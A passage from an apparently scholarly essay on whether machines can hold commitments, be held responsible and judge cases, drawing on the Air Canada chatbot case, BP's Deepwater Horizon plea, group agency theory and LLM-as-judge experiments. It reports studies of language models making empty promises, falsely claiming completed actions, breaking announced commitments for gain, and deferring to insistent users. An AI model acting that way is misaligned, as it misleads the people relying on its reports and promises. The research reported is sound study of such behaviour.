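Moffatt complained that Air Canada had let him down, not that it had been inconsistent with itself. A promise is made to somebody, and an agent can keep all its private goals and still let that person down. Levesque and colleagues show this with an example of two drivers. Driver A is leading driver B home until B recognises the way, and each privately intends to do his part. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, his goal has become impossible, so the definition lets him drop it. He can then speed off and leave B puzzled on the road.

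They therefore add that in a joint commitment, a driver who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible must adopt the goal of telling the other driver, and keep it until both know. Levesque and colleagues conclude that a party to a contract must both do what was agreed and be prepared to show the other party that it is done. A refund program built this way would have had to tell Moffatt when it found that the airline allowed no late claims. Moffatt instead learned about the rule from employees, after booking.

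Neither definition mentions feelings. Both require only functional beliefs and goals, like those Semler gave her robot. This is a reply to the objection Purves and colleagues would raise, that machines have no beliefs or goals.

A sceptic about machine commitment can also object that the definitions describe an agent that keeps its goals, but not what makes it keep them when it would benefit from breaking its word. In people, guilt seems to be part of the explanation.

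### Guilt and deposits

The economist Robert Frank argued that such emotions are useful because they stop us from doing what would benefit us at the moment. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another. Many valuable arrangements require people to commit to actions that will later look unattractive, and nobody offers these arrangements to a person known to cheat whenever it is advantageous.

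*Passions within Reason*, Frank's later book, opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains that, in Frank's theory, the killers acted against their own interests, as does a person whose guilt stops him from stealing a friend's wallet. The theory depends on distinguishing immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. The honest man leaves the wallet alone because he would feel terrible if he took it, not because he calculates that honesty will benefit him in the end. Over a lifetime, though, this disposition may earn him more than the wallets would have.

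A deposit can have the same effect without the feeling. Suppose a supplier wants a contract worth 30 to him if he delivers as promised, but once paid he could gain a further 40 by delivering something worse. If he has nothing else at stake, his customer can see that he would gain by cheating, so she refuses the contract and he gets nothing. Now suppose he first hands 60 to a third party, who will return it only if he delivers properly. Cheating would gain him 40 but lose him the 60, leaving him 20 worse off than if he kept his promise. Because the customer can see this, she signs. He delivers, earns his 30 and gets the deposit back.

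Guilt that he would pay 60 to avoid gives the same result, and it works even if nobody else finds out, because he knows he cheated. With these figures, the deposit deters him only if the chance that the third party finds out is above two thirds. If the chance is one half, he expects to forfeit only 30, which is less than the 40 he gains by cheating.

Guilt can reassure only a customer who knows about it, and it is easy to fake. *Guilt*, a post on a discussion forum, describes an imaginary attorney, Dewey, who whips himself in public after swindling a client. His rival, Ms Wolfram, could do the same, but she doesn't care enough about the money to go through a whipping after every swindle, so she would do better to stop swindling. Dewey's display is credible because a cheat would not be willing to go through it. A chatbot's apology lacks this credibility because the chatbot gives up nothing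 to produce it.

For the deposit to restrain a machine, the machine needs three things. It needs assets, or somebody must put them up on its behalf. It must persist until the forfeit falls due, or there will be nobody left to penalise. And it has to be sensitive to the loss, so that the prospect of losing 60 changes what it does. If c is the chance that the breach comes to light while the agent still exists, and w is the weight the agent gives to a unit of loss compared with a unit of gain, then keeping the promise pays when

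w × c × 60 > 40

With c = 1 and w = 1, the left side is 60 and the agent keeps its word. If the agent gives losses half the weight of gains, so that w = 0.5, the left side is 30 and the deposit is useless. For a program, w is a number in a decision rule. Having experience does not guarantee a high w, since three of the Iowa patients chose from decks they knew were bad.

Air Canada's chatbot had none of the three, as far as anyone knows, but the airline had all of them. It had money, it would still exist when Moffatt complained, and it said it would update the chatbot. Requiring a machine-run company to hold capital relies on the same mechanism.

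The deposit protects the customer whether or not the weight w is felt, because the customer only needs the goods. But a deposit is a poor example of binding oneself, because it works by making the promise more profitable to keep than to break. A supplier with no scruples would keep his promise to save his 60, and we would not call him committed to his customers. A closer substitute for guilt would be a fixed internal penalty of 60 for breaking a promise, built into how the agent chooses and applied whether or not anyone was watching. Such an agent would give up a real gain of 40 to keep its word. It would act as Frank's honest man does with the wallet, except that it might not feel terrible. Its partners would still need to know that the penalty was there, which is difficult with a language model because nobody can tell from its code how it is disposed to act.

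### Promises by language models

Current language models often fail at an earlier stage, by promising things they cannot do. A chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow usually does not run again until that person writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment and distinguish three kinds. The chatbot may lack the tool, as when it promises an email but cannot send one. It may not be running at the time. Or the promise may depend on a third party it has no power to instruct, as when it tells a customer that a colleague will ring back. Air Canada's chatbot came closest to the third kind, since only the airline could pay the refund.

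The experiment used 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and four small models that anyone can download and run. Without tools or any information about how they were running, the models failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable OpenAI model, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it said that it could not do what the user asked.

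These rates are somewhat uncertain. Tang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade all the responses, including its own, and two people who checked a sample found that it labelled too many replies as empty promises. Even if every such disagreement is counted in the small models' favour, the failure rate is at least 31.5%. Tang and colleagues also wrote just over half of the requests themselves, partly because people rarely ask chatbots to do things later. On commands that users had given to voice assistants, the failure rate was 26.2%.

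Ordinary engineering changes reduced the failures. A short paragraph telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote, and could not contact anyone, lowered the rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. In a version where the models had a scheduling tool, the rate was 14.8%, and adding the paragraph made no difference. The models still never used the tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that mainly asked the user for details. When a model does schedule a reminder, a calendar entry, rather than anything in the model, persists until the next morning. Plenty of people keep their promises in the same way, even if it may seem a thin sort of commitment.

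A model loses nothing by sending a reminder, so this experiment doesn't test whether models keep promises they would gain by breaking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested that with nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games from economics. In one game, three players have 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. If all three announce that they will put in 5 and do so, each ends with 7.5. If one of them puts in nothing instead, that player ends with 10 and the other two with 5 each. Each model received all the announcements, including its own, before choosing privately. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty, so the models were in the supplier's situation without the deposit.

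The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of situations on average. Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by who gained from them:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did so when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The model does not gain and the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

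So the models were about half as likely to take a profit when the group would suffer for it. They may have been reluctant to harm the others, or to go back on an announcement that the others were counting on. Running the same games without announcements would help separate these explanations.

The experiment is weak evidence that language models are faithless, because the researchers assigned each announcement and told the model to maximise its own payout. A person playing a game who read on a card that she had "announced" 5 tokens probably wouldn't feel bound by it either. Shi and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would also break their own, but people often feel most bound by what they chose to say, and the same could be true of a system that has learned from people. Some departures also benefited everyone, and no sensible promisee would object to those.

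Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate how far the models' explanations acknowledged the breach in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking. For most of the models, most explanations showed little sign that a promise was involved. The models were prompted for only brief reasoning, so they may have represented the promise without mentioning it. But an agent that has lost track of a promise will struggle to explain why it broke it, and so to answer for that choice.

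Shi and colleagues suggest testing penalties for inconsistency. One such penalty would be the loss of a deposit. Models told to maximise their payout would presumably keep their promises once the deposit exceeded the gain from breaking them. This would show that they are sensitive to losses, at least as numbers in a prompt. A better test of commitment would be to drop that instruction, let the models make their own promises, and see whether they kept them when they could gain by breaking them and nobody would find out.

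### Standing by a claim

People also commit themselves when they assert things. Someone who tells a friend that the museum is open on Mondays has committed to that being true, and should give up the claim if they find the door locked, but not just because the friend frowns. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, argues that this kind of commitment requires reflective self-consciousness, which most discussions of machines leave out. This is the capacity to make up one's own mind, and to own, defend and revise what one thinks. It is distinct from experiential awareness, which this debate calls phenomenal consciousness.

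Rousse's example of experience without commitment is a cat that has learned to associate the sound of a tin opener with food. The cat has experience as it waits, but it cannot ask itself whether the sound is good evidence of dinner. A person who judges that a food truck is closed, because it has begun to rain and the window is coming down, can withdraw the judgement when the sky clears and the window opens again. Cats and people both have experience, but we hold only people to account for what they assert. On this view, commitment requires something with more structure than experience alone.

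Rousse divides that structure into six capacities. The subject must be able to guide itself by the rules of a practice, form commitments about what is true, preserve them over time, notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence, revise them when they prove mistaken, and explain all this to others when asked. Cohen and Levesque's agent has several of these capacities, since it holds a goal over time and drops it in response to its beliefs about the world. It does not have to explain itself to anyone, though the drivers in the convoy must at least report that they are giving up.

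Rousse then turns these capacities into requirements for engineers. A system would need to keep a lasting record of its assertions and treat them as positions it has taken, not just as earlier text. It would need to detect conflicts between those positions and the evidence, and be motivated to resolve them in favour of the truth. Its corrections would have to last beyond the conversation. Rousse thinks current language models clearly fail to meet these requirements. He writes that they often give in at once when a user challenges a correct answer without giving a reason, and that training on human approval encourages this by rewarding deference. In his view, a model that admits a mistake is only producing a reply that fits the conversation.

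Rousse gives no measurements for his claim about deference, and models differ and change quickly. An experiment would have to challenge both right and wrong answers, sometimes with good evidence and sometimes with mere insistence. A model that never gave way would be as uncommitted to the truth as one that always did, because neither would be responding to the evidence. The experiment should also check whether a correction in one conversation affects the next, which it does not in standard deployments. A memory tool would help with that, though Rousse would say that a model can store a claim without owning it.

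Rousse's point about persistence is harder to answer. Developers retrain models, restore earlier versions, and run many copies at once. If one copy makes a promise on Monday and a retrained version replaces it on Tuesday, it is unclear who should keep the promise or whose deposit is at risk. Companies can keep promises while their staff change because the law and their own records tie the promise to the company. An artificial agent could perhaps have a similar identity, tied to an account or registered name rather than to any one copy. That arrangement would satisfy creditors, but Rousse seems to want a subject with a continuing life of its own.

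Rousse is less definite about whether such a subject must feel anything. He thinks reflective self-consciousness depends on experience in humans, but he takes seriously a suggestion by Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton that a system might have the relevant capacities without experience. He allows that such a system might act with dependable moral competence, but writes that it would still be unable to "give a damn", because it would have no "experiential skin in the game". Earlier in the paper, he counted the six capacities as elements of what Haugeland called giving a damn about what is so. In that earlier sense, a machine that defended its true claims, withdrew its false ones, and was motivated to do both would already care to some extent, whereas in the later sense it would not care at all unless it could feel. Rousse does not explain what the feeling would add to the motive.

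## The convicted company and responsibility without feeling

Criminal courts already punish companies, a kind of agent that, on most views, feels nothing. A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Prosecutors can also charge it with crimes as serious as manslaughter. If a company can really be responsible for such a crime, premise 3 is wrong, at least about responsibility.

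### BP's plea and the men on the rig

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers. In *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the US Department of Justice announced in January 2013 that BP had pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts: 11 of manslaughter, one of obstructing Congress, and two under environmental laws. The obstruction count concerned the size of the leak. BP publicly estimated it at 5,000 barrels a day, although its own engineers had much higher figures. Scientists later concluded that the well had leaked more than 60,000 barrels a day.

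BP had to pay $4 billion, at the time the largest criminal penalty in American history. About $2.4 billion of this was for restoring the coast and its wildlife, and $350 million was for better ways of preventing and cleaning up spills. The court also put the company on probation for five years, the legal maximum, and made it hire outside monitors for safety and ethics. Because the company paid, its shareholders bore the loss, though few of them can have known anything about the well.

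Only the company was convicted for the deaths, and nobody went to prison. BP admitted that its two most senior supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, had seen clear signs of danger, failed to take obvious steps, and negligently caused the deaths. The department announced manslaughter charges against both men in *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*. A judge threw out half of these charges, and prosecutors later dropped the rest. Insurance Journal (2016) reports that Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution offence in a deal that gave him ten months' probation, 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence. According to The Maritime Executive's *Deepwater Horizon Supervisor Gets Probation*, prosecutors charged only two other employees. A jury acquitted one, and the other got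 six months' probation.

This doesn't show that BP was a wrongdoer in its own right. American federal law generally makes a company liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, and the plea named two employees' negligence as the cause. A sceptic can read the plea as a way to make the company pay for two men's faults. But Lanny Breuer, who headed the department's Criminal Division, blamed BP's "culture of privileging profit over prudence", and a culture belongs to a group rather than to one supervisor. The plea was valid whether or not a company can be at fault for its culture, beyond the faults of the people in it.

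### What makes a group responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company can be at fault in this way. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, they hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and controls which one it takes. List restates these conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* as moral agency, knowledge and control. The group must also be an agent, with something like beliefs and goals that it acts on. A firm qualifies, unlike pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, because economists explain what it does by attributing aims to it and, List thinks, could not explain it as well otherwise.

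List and Pettit use a result about voting to answer the objection that a company's judgements are only those of its members. Suppose a company will drill only if the well is sealed, the pressure test is reliable and the emergency valve works. Each of its three directors doubts a different condition.

| | Well sealed? | Test reliable? | Valve works? | Safe to drill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
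| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director thinks that drilling is unsafe. But the directors accept each condition by two votes to one, so if the board votes on the conditions separately and draws the conclusion from the results, the company will judge that drilling is safe. This judgement depends entirely on the directors' votes, even though no director shares it.

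The directors may still be to blame, since each of them could see where the votes were leading and object. List blames members for the parts they play, such as carrying out an action, authorising it or designing the organisation. But he thinks their combined blame can be less than the harm seems to warrant. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap.

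As List points out, wanting to fill a gap doesn't prove that something can fill it. A company qualifies because it can meet the three conditions through its board, records and ethics committee. Outsiders can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". None of this requires the company itself to feel anything.

List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet the same conditions. He describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. The makers of a sufficiently autonomous machine would not always be responsible for what it did, just as parents are not usually responsible for what their adult children do. He doesn't claim that any existing system qualifies. Until one does, he wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if a legal representative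 takes full responsibility, backed by money or insurance. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring machines to be moral is too onerous when there are other ways to check their quality. He adds that transferring responsibility only applies rules we already have good reason to apply to groups.

List treats whether a being has moral claims of its own as a separate question, and he thinks such claims require experience, or at least the potential for it. A company or a machine could therefore have duties to us while we had none to it for its own sake, which is strange for a moral agent but not contradictory.

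### Whether the people inside supply the feeling

Unlike Semler's robot, a company is made up of people who feel. BP's managers could be ashamed of the deaths even if BP could not. Perhaps a company can fairly be blamed only because its members can feel, in which case convicting companies sets no precedent for convicting machines. List reports a referee's version of this objection, that an organisation may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. He answers that the organisation only has to respond, however it does so.

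Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, denies that the members' experience can give the company a mind. He considers Otto, a man with a poor memory who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. Some philosophers think the notebook is literally part of Otto's memory. Baddorf argues that even if they are right, the notebook only extends Otto's mind and doesn't create a second one. Similarly, an office calendar might be part of the minds of the employees who use it without giving their employer a mind. Baddorf also holds that only something capable of experience can have a mind, so he concludes that companies have none.

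*What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010) presents evidence that the intuition that companies feel nothing depends partly on culture, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on that intuition alone. List appeals instead to neuroscience, which links consciousness to much denser feedback between parts than any company has.

Following the philosopher David Shoemaker, Baddorf distinguishes three ways of responding to someone who has done wrong: we may despise her character, feel disappointed in her judgement, or be angry with her for slighting us. He accepts that companies can deserve the first two. Anger is different, he argues, because when we are angry we want the offender to appreciate what the slight was like for the victim, and nobody can appreciate that without feeling something. A company cannot feel anything, so anger at the company itself cannot achieve this.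 That would explain Madva's claim that nobody can wholeheartedly blame a zombie.

Baddorf's second argument rests on a theory of meaning in which only conscious states have meaning in their own right. On this theory, a company's "belief" that a well is safe is about the well only because observers find it useful to interpret the company that way. The company's guilt would then depend on what observers find useful, and it should not. Bernáth made a similar complaint about theories that define responsibility by its usefulness. But someone who thinks beliefs are functional states will reject this theory of meaning, and Baddorf does not defend it at length.

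### A company's guilt

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt. On their account, a guilty person believes that she is to blame because she showed too little regard for someone, and her attention keeps returning to it. She feels regret, accepts treatment that would otherwise be insulting, compensates her victims and changes her ways. At least some of this must be sincere rather than tactical. They argue that if a company can have its own equivalents of beliefs and desires, it can also have a state that plays the same part in moral life. They leave open whether this would be guilt in the full sense.

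Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals that is committed to both profit and protecting the environment. When the two conflict, the directors may vote to weaken the environmental commitment even though they all care about the environment, because they reason from Acme's goals, not their own. A company might regret something in a similar way. If Acme poisoned a river, its board could resolve that Acme was to blame, keep the matter on its agenda, compensate the people downstream and forbid the practice. Employees would carry out these decisions whether or not they felt guilty.

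It is hard to tell whether BP had anything like this. It admitted the crimes, paid, and accepted monitors, as a remorseful company would. But a company without remorse might have done the same to avoid a trial, and BP had already hidden the size of the leak from Congress. Better evidence would be an action BP had no tactical reason to take, such as reporting a fault that no inspector would have found.

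Baddorf replies that the functions on this list can operate even when nobody has done anything morally wrong. For example, a gym teacher might shame a pupil into concentrating, apologising to his teammates and playing better. He thinks the pain of guilt is also part of how an offender comes to appreciate what the victim suffered.

This seems right about anger at a friend, from whom an apology and better behaviour may not be enough. But people angry with a company may not want it to feel anything. They may want the truth, compensation and safer wells, all of which a company can provide. At least one parent wanted more than the company's conviction. Fox News' *Manslaughter charges dropped for BP supervisors in 2010 oil spill* reports that Keith Jones, whose son Gordon died on the rig, was disappointed by the decision to drop the most serious charges against the supervisors, which came after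 BP had pleaded guilty to manslaughter. He may have wanted somebody to suffer, or he may only have wanted the men who were there to answer for what they did.

### With nobody inside

Björnsson and Hess say that Acme would rely on its members, committees or consultants to judge whether its conduct met its moral commitments. So even if Acme's guilt is not the guilt of any employee, the people who notice that a poisoned river matters know what it is like to be ill or afraid. Presumably every convicted company has had such people in it.

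Companies are therefore weaker support for responsible machines than List suggests. They give us reason to think that something we hold responsible need not itself feel, but they cannot show that responsibility could exist in a system where nothing feels. Nobody has tried to hold such a system responsible the way courts hold companies responsible. The company without human managers proposed in Delaware would come closer to testing this.

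A machine without consciousness would have to do for itself what Acme's employees do for Acme. It would have to notice that it had harmed someone, attribute the harm to its own choice, keep attending to it, accept a loss and change. The emotion-like states that researchers found in Claude are too short-lived for this. A lasting record of past wrongs, with a rule that gives it weight in later decisions, would be closer to the functional description of guilt, and engineers could presumably build one.

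The machine would still have learned which harms are serious from people who had felt them, so a defender of premise 3 can say that the system still depends on people who feel, through its training data instead of through people inside it. Children also learn much of their morality from others, but unlike the machine, they can check it against what hurts them.

### What punishment is for

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing in 2007 about weapons that choose their own targets, argued that machines cannot be responsible because nobody can punish them. In a passage List quotes, he says we could blame the officer who ordered the weapon's use, but we would then sometimes hold him responsible for what he could not control. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the officer or to the people they might kill. He assumed that punishment must make its target suffer.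 But people punish for at least five reasons, and only some of them require anyone to suffer.

Deterrence works only on an agent whose decisions change when it faces a possible loss. Suppose a company could save $10 million by skipping tests on a well, which would add a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster costing $4 billion. The expected cost of skipping the tests is $20 million, so a company that weighs its losses will run them, and it doesn't need to feel dread to do so. Fines can still fail to deter if the manager who saves the $10 million gets a bonus this year and has left by the time of the disaster. A machine doing the manager's job would get no bonus. But if its makers can set how heavily it weighs losses, they can probably also train it not to skip the tests, and threatening the makers would do more good than threatening the machine.

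Prevention means stopping the offender from offending again. Prison does this to people. No court can imprison a company, but regulators can withdraw its permits, and an owner can switch off a machine. The target need not suffer or even be responsible, since manufacturers also recall cars with bad brakes to prevent further harm.

Reform changes the offender's disposition to offend. BP had to strengthen its safety procedures, and the ethics monitor was supposed to improve its code of conduct. Remorse helps change that disposition in people, while new procedures can change it in a company and retraining can change it in a machine. Véliz's contrast between reprogramming and persuading suggests that most retraining is only repair, but this is less clear for a system that could pass Lu's test by revising its own principles. Reform differs from repair in that the offender changes for a reason,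 which doesn't obviously involve suffering.

Retribution seems to require someone who can suffer. A retributivist holds that wrongdoers deserve to undergo something bad in proportion to what they did, even if no further good comes of it. Sarah Vance, the judge who sentenced BP, found that it would "feel the full brunt of the penalties", but on most views a company cannot literally feel anything. Its shareholders felt the fine, but they had not killed anyone. If any setback to a company's goals counted as something bad it undergoes, then losing a game would also count as punishment for a chess program.

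In a 2016 article, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher argued that when people suffer harm, they look for someone who deserves to suffer in return. As robots cause more harm, there will often be nobody suitable, because the robot is not a fit target and its makers may have done nothing bad enough. People might then turn on scapegoats or lose trust in the law, though Danaher also saw an opportunity for people who want less retribution. Something like this gap already exists without robots. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the company was convicted of manslaughter but could not suffer for it, and neither of the two men was convicted of that crime.

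A retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap. A machine that met List's conditions could be fully responsible for a death and still leave the victim's family with nobody to punish as they wished. So Sparrow's argument succeeds only if being responsible means deserving to suffer. That is one common idea of responsibility, but another is answering for a choice, which doesn't imply deserving to suffer.

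The fifth purpose, condemnation, is to declare that what happened was a wrong and not just a misfortune. Breuer hoped that BP's admission would bring "some measure of justice" to the families, and Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Pleads Guilty to Manslaughter, Owes $4B in Criminal Settlement* (2013) reports that Vance heard from them before she approved the plea. The declaration can reach the families and the public regardless of what the offender feels, but if it is also meant for the offender, the offender must be able to take it in.

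The philosopher Kenneth Himma thinks that moral agency requires consciousness. On the usual view, a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Himma argues that both abilities presuppose consciousness, though the definition doesn't mention it. He also argues that praise and censure are rational only toward beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. If he is right, it was irrational to censure BP unless the censure was really meant for its people.

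His argument is more convincing about praise than about censure, and even Semler thought some praise would be wasted on her robot. People who censure someone usually want an explanation, an apology or a change of conduct, as well as shame. If a machine could explain itself and change because of what someone said to it, censuring it would be sensible, though the person doing so might find it unsatisfying.

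### Answering to a forum

Political scientists call an agent accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction (Kun 2025, *Can AI be Accountable?*). Accountability in this sense doesn't depend on anger or shame. Kun's example is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215, under which 25 barons were to hold the king of England to his promises. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and the 25 could use force if he refused, whether or not he felt ashamed.

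Kun thinks too many of today's AI systems fail on all three counts. A test case would be a current language model that decides refunds for an airline, where a customer complains to a tribunal.

If the tribunal asked the model why it refused, it would get a fluent explanation that might not describe what caused the refusal. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, models that broke promises mostly gave reasons that barely acknowledged the promise. Records would be more reliable. List mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's inputs and internal states as a flight recorder does. Tools such as the Jacobian lens might help investigators interpret some of those states. The airline or the developer would control most of this information, so the tribunal would need the power to make them hand it over. BP controlled the information about its well and gave Congress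 a figure less than a tenth of the true one.

The model would seem to do better at discussion, because it would discuss the refund for as long as anyone liked. But accountability requires that the discussion be able to change something. If Rousse is right that language models often give in to whoever insists, the tribunal learns little from the model's agreement. Since corrections do not normally outlast a conversation, the tribunal would have to talk to the developer or the airline to get a lasting change.

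The model falls furthest short on sanctions. It has no money, and nobody knows whether being switched off would be a loss to it. A forum with enough power could order the airline to retrain or withdraw it, but the airline would bear the cost. Kun allows for this by letting whoever is responsible for the AI answer to the forum. He thinks a sanction should aim to improve future conduct, including by bringing about better versions of the system. The tribunal dealt with Air Canada in roughly this way, except that it ordered only compensation.

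The model falls short because it lacks reliable records, lasting memory and assets of its own. Engineers and legislators could supply all three without making anything that feels. Taking money from a machine's account could then deter it, as forfeiting a deposit would, but a defender of premise 3 will ask whether this is a sanction if the machine does not mind the loss.

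## The language model as judge and whether verdicts need sympathy

Humans decided the cases of Parks, Air Canada and BP. Legal scholars have recently given cases to language models to see whether they decide them as a judge would. The best-known test uses a case from an earlier experiment on U.S. federal judges.

### Two generals and two precedents

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave the judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in neighbouring Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. Both sides accepted that he had not aimed his help specifically at the crimes. The appeal was about whether the law required this "specific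 direction" for a conviction.

The researchers varied the defendant and the precedent. In some files the general was Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In others he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". Each file also contained one of two earlier decisions by the same tribunal. One mentioned specific direction as a requirement while discussing something else, and the other examined the question at length and rejected the requirement. A defendant's character has no bearing on what "aiding and abetting" means, so in theory only the precedent should have mattered.

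The study's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's vote, and the convictions upheld were as follows.

| Defendant | Precedent favours the defence | Precedent favours the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 13 cases out of 15 (87%) and Horvat's in 7 out of 17 (41%). They upheld 9 convictions out of 14 when the precedent favoured the defence and 11 out of 18 when it favoured the prosecution, so the precedent made almost no difference. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons dealt with the statute, the precedent and policy. One judge alluded to Horvat's remorse but set it aside and upheld his conviction.

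These are small numbers, and three judges apparently voted to overturn the conviction by mistake, since they wrote reasons for upholding it. Correcting their votes narrows the gap between the defendants from 45 percentage points to about 40. The judges also may not have been responding to sympathy, because the two generals differed in nationality as well as in remorse. Judges who thought worse of Serbs would have produced the same pattern.

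Later experiments had mixed results. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), 299 judges in seven countries decided the same appeal. Some judges outside the United States received a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on the same facts. Even so, the effect of precedent was barely detectable, and probably smaller than the effect of the defendant. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

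### GPT-4o hears the appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They varied the defendant and the precedent as Spamann and Klöhn had done, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant did not.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but neither prompt worked. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted from the paper and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary describes this tendency as "deeply embedded in its architecture", but that goes beyond the evidence, because a tendency that survives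 a change of prompt might still disappear with different training.

The results for law students make it doubtful that GPT-4o ignored Horvat's remorse because it cannot feel sorry for anyone. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' decisions, like GPT-4o's, followed the precedent and not the defendant. The students could presumably feel sympathy as well as any judge, so a lack of feeling is not needed to explain this way of deciding.

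Posner suggested another explanation in a lecture in April 2026. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he thinks language models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which give a judge's formal reasons and leave out whatever else influenced her. A model trained on the written reasons in the war-crimes experiment, for example, would learn that judges discuss precedent, but not that they let off the general who was sorry. Law students read many of the same opinions and have not yet seen much of how judges reach their decisions.

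### Later models and other cases

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger comparison, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They gave short cases in which law and justice conflicted to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do what was just, whereas people gave some weight to both. Prompts about sympathy made the models a little less rigid, as did asking them to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran's failure with GPT-4o therefore does not hold in every case.

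The models must have had some ability to identify the just outcome, since they switched to it when told to, but they did not weigh justice against the law. In the economists' model of a decision, this amounts to giving one consideration nearly all the weight and letting the user's instruction determine which one. A defender of the claim about judgement can fairly say that working out the weights was the part that required judgement, and that the models left it to whoever wrote the prompt.

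Rigidity has advantages in a judge. In his lecture, Posner described an experiment in which human judges and language models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's.

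That consistency may not hold when the wording changes. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal language and found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. In a real dispute, each side would look for the phrasing that helped it. The models' interpretations also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's, which matters because American courts often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a text.

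Different models also give conflicting answers. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. These were recommendations to a party, not rulings, but a court that used one of these systems would also be adopting a view about promises.

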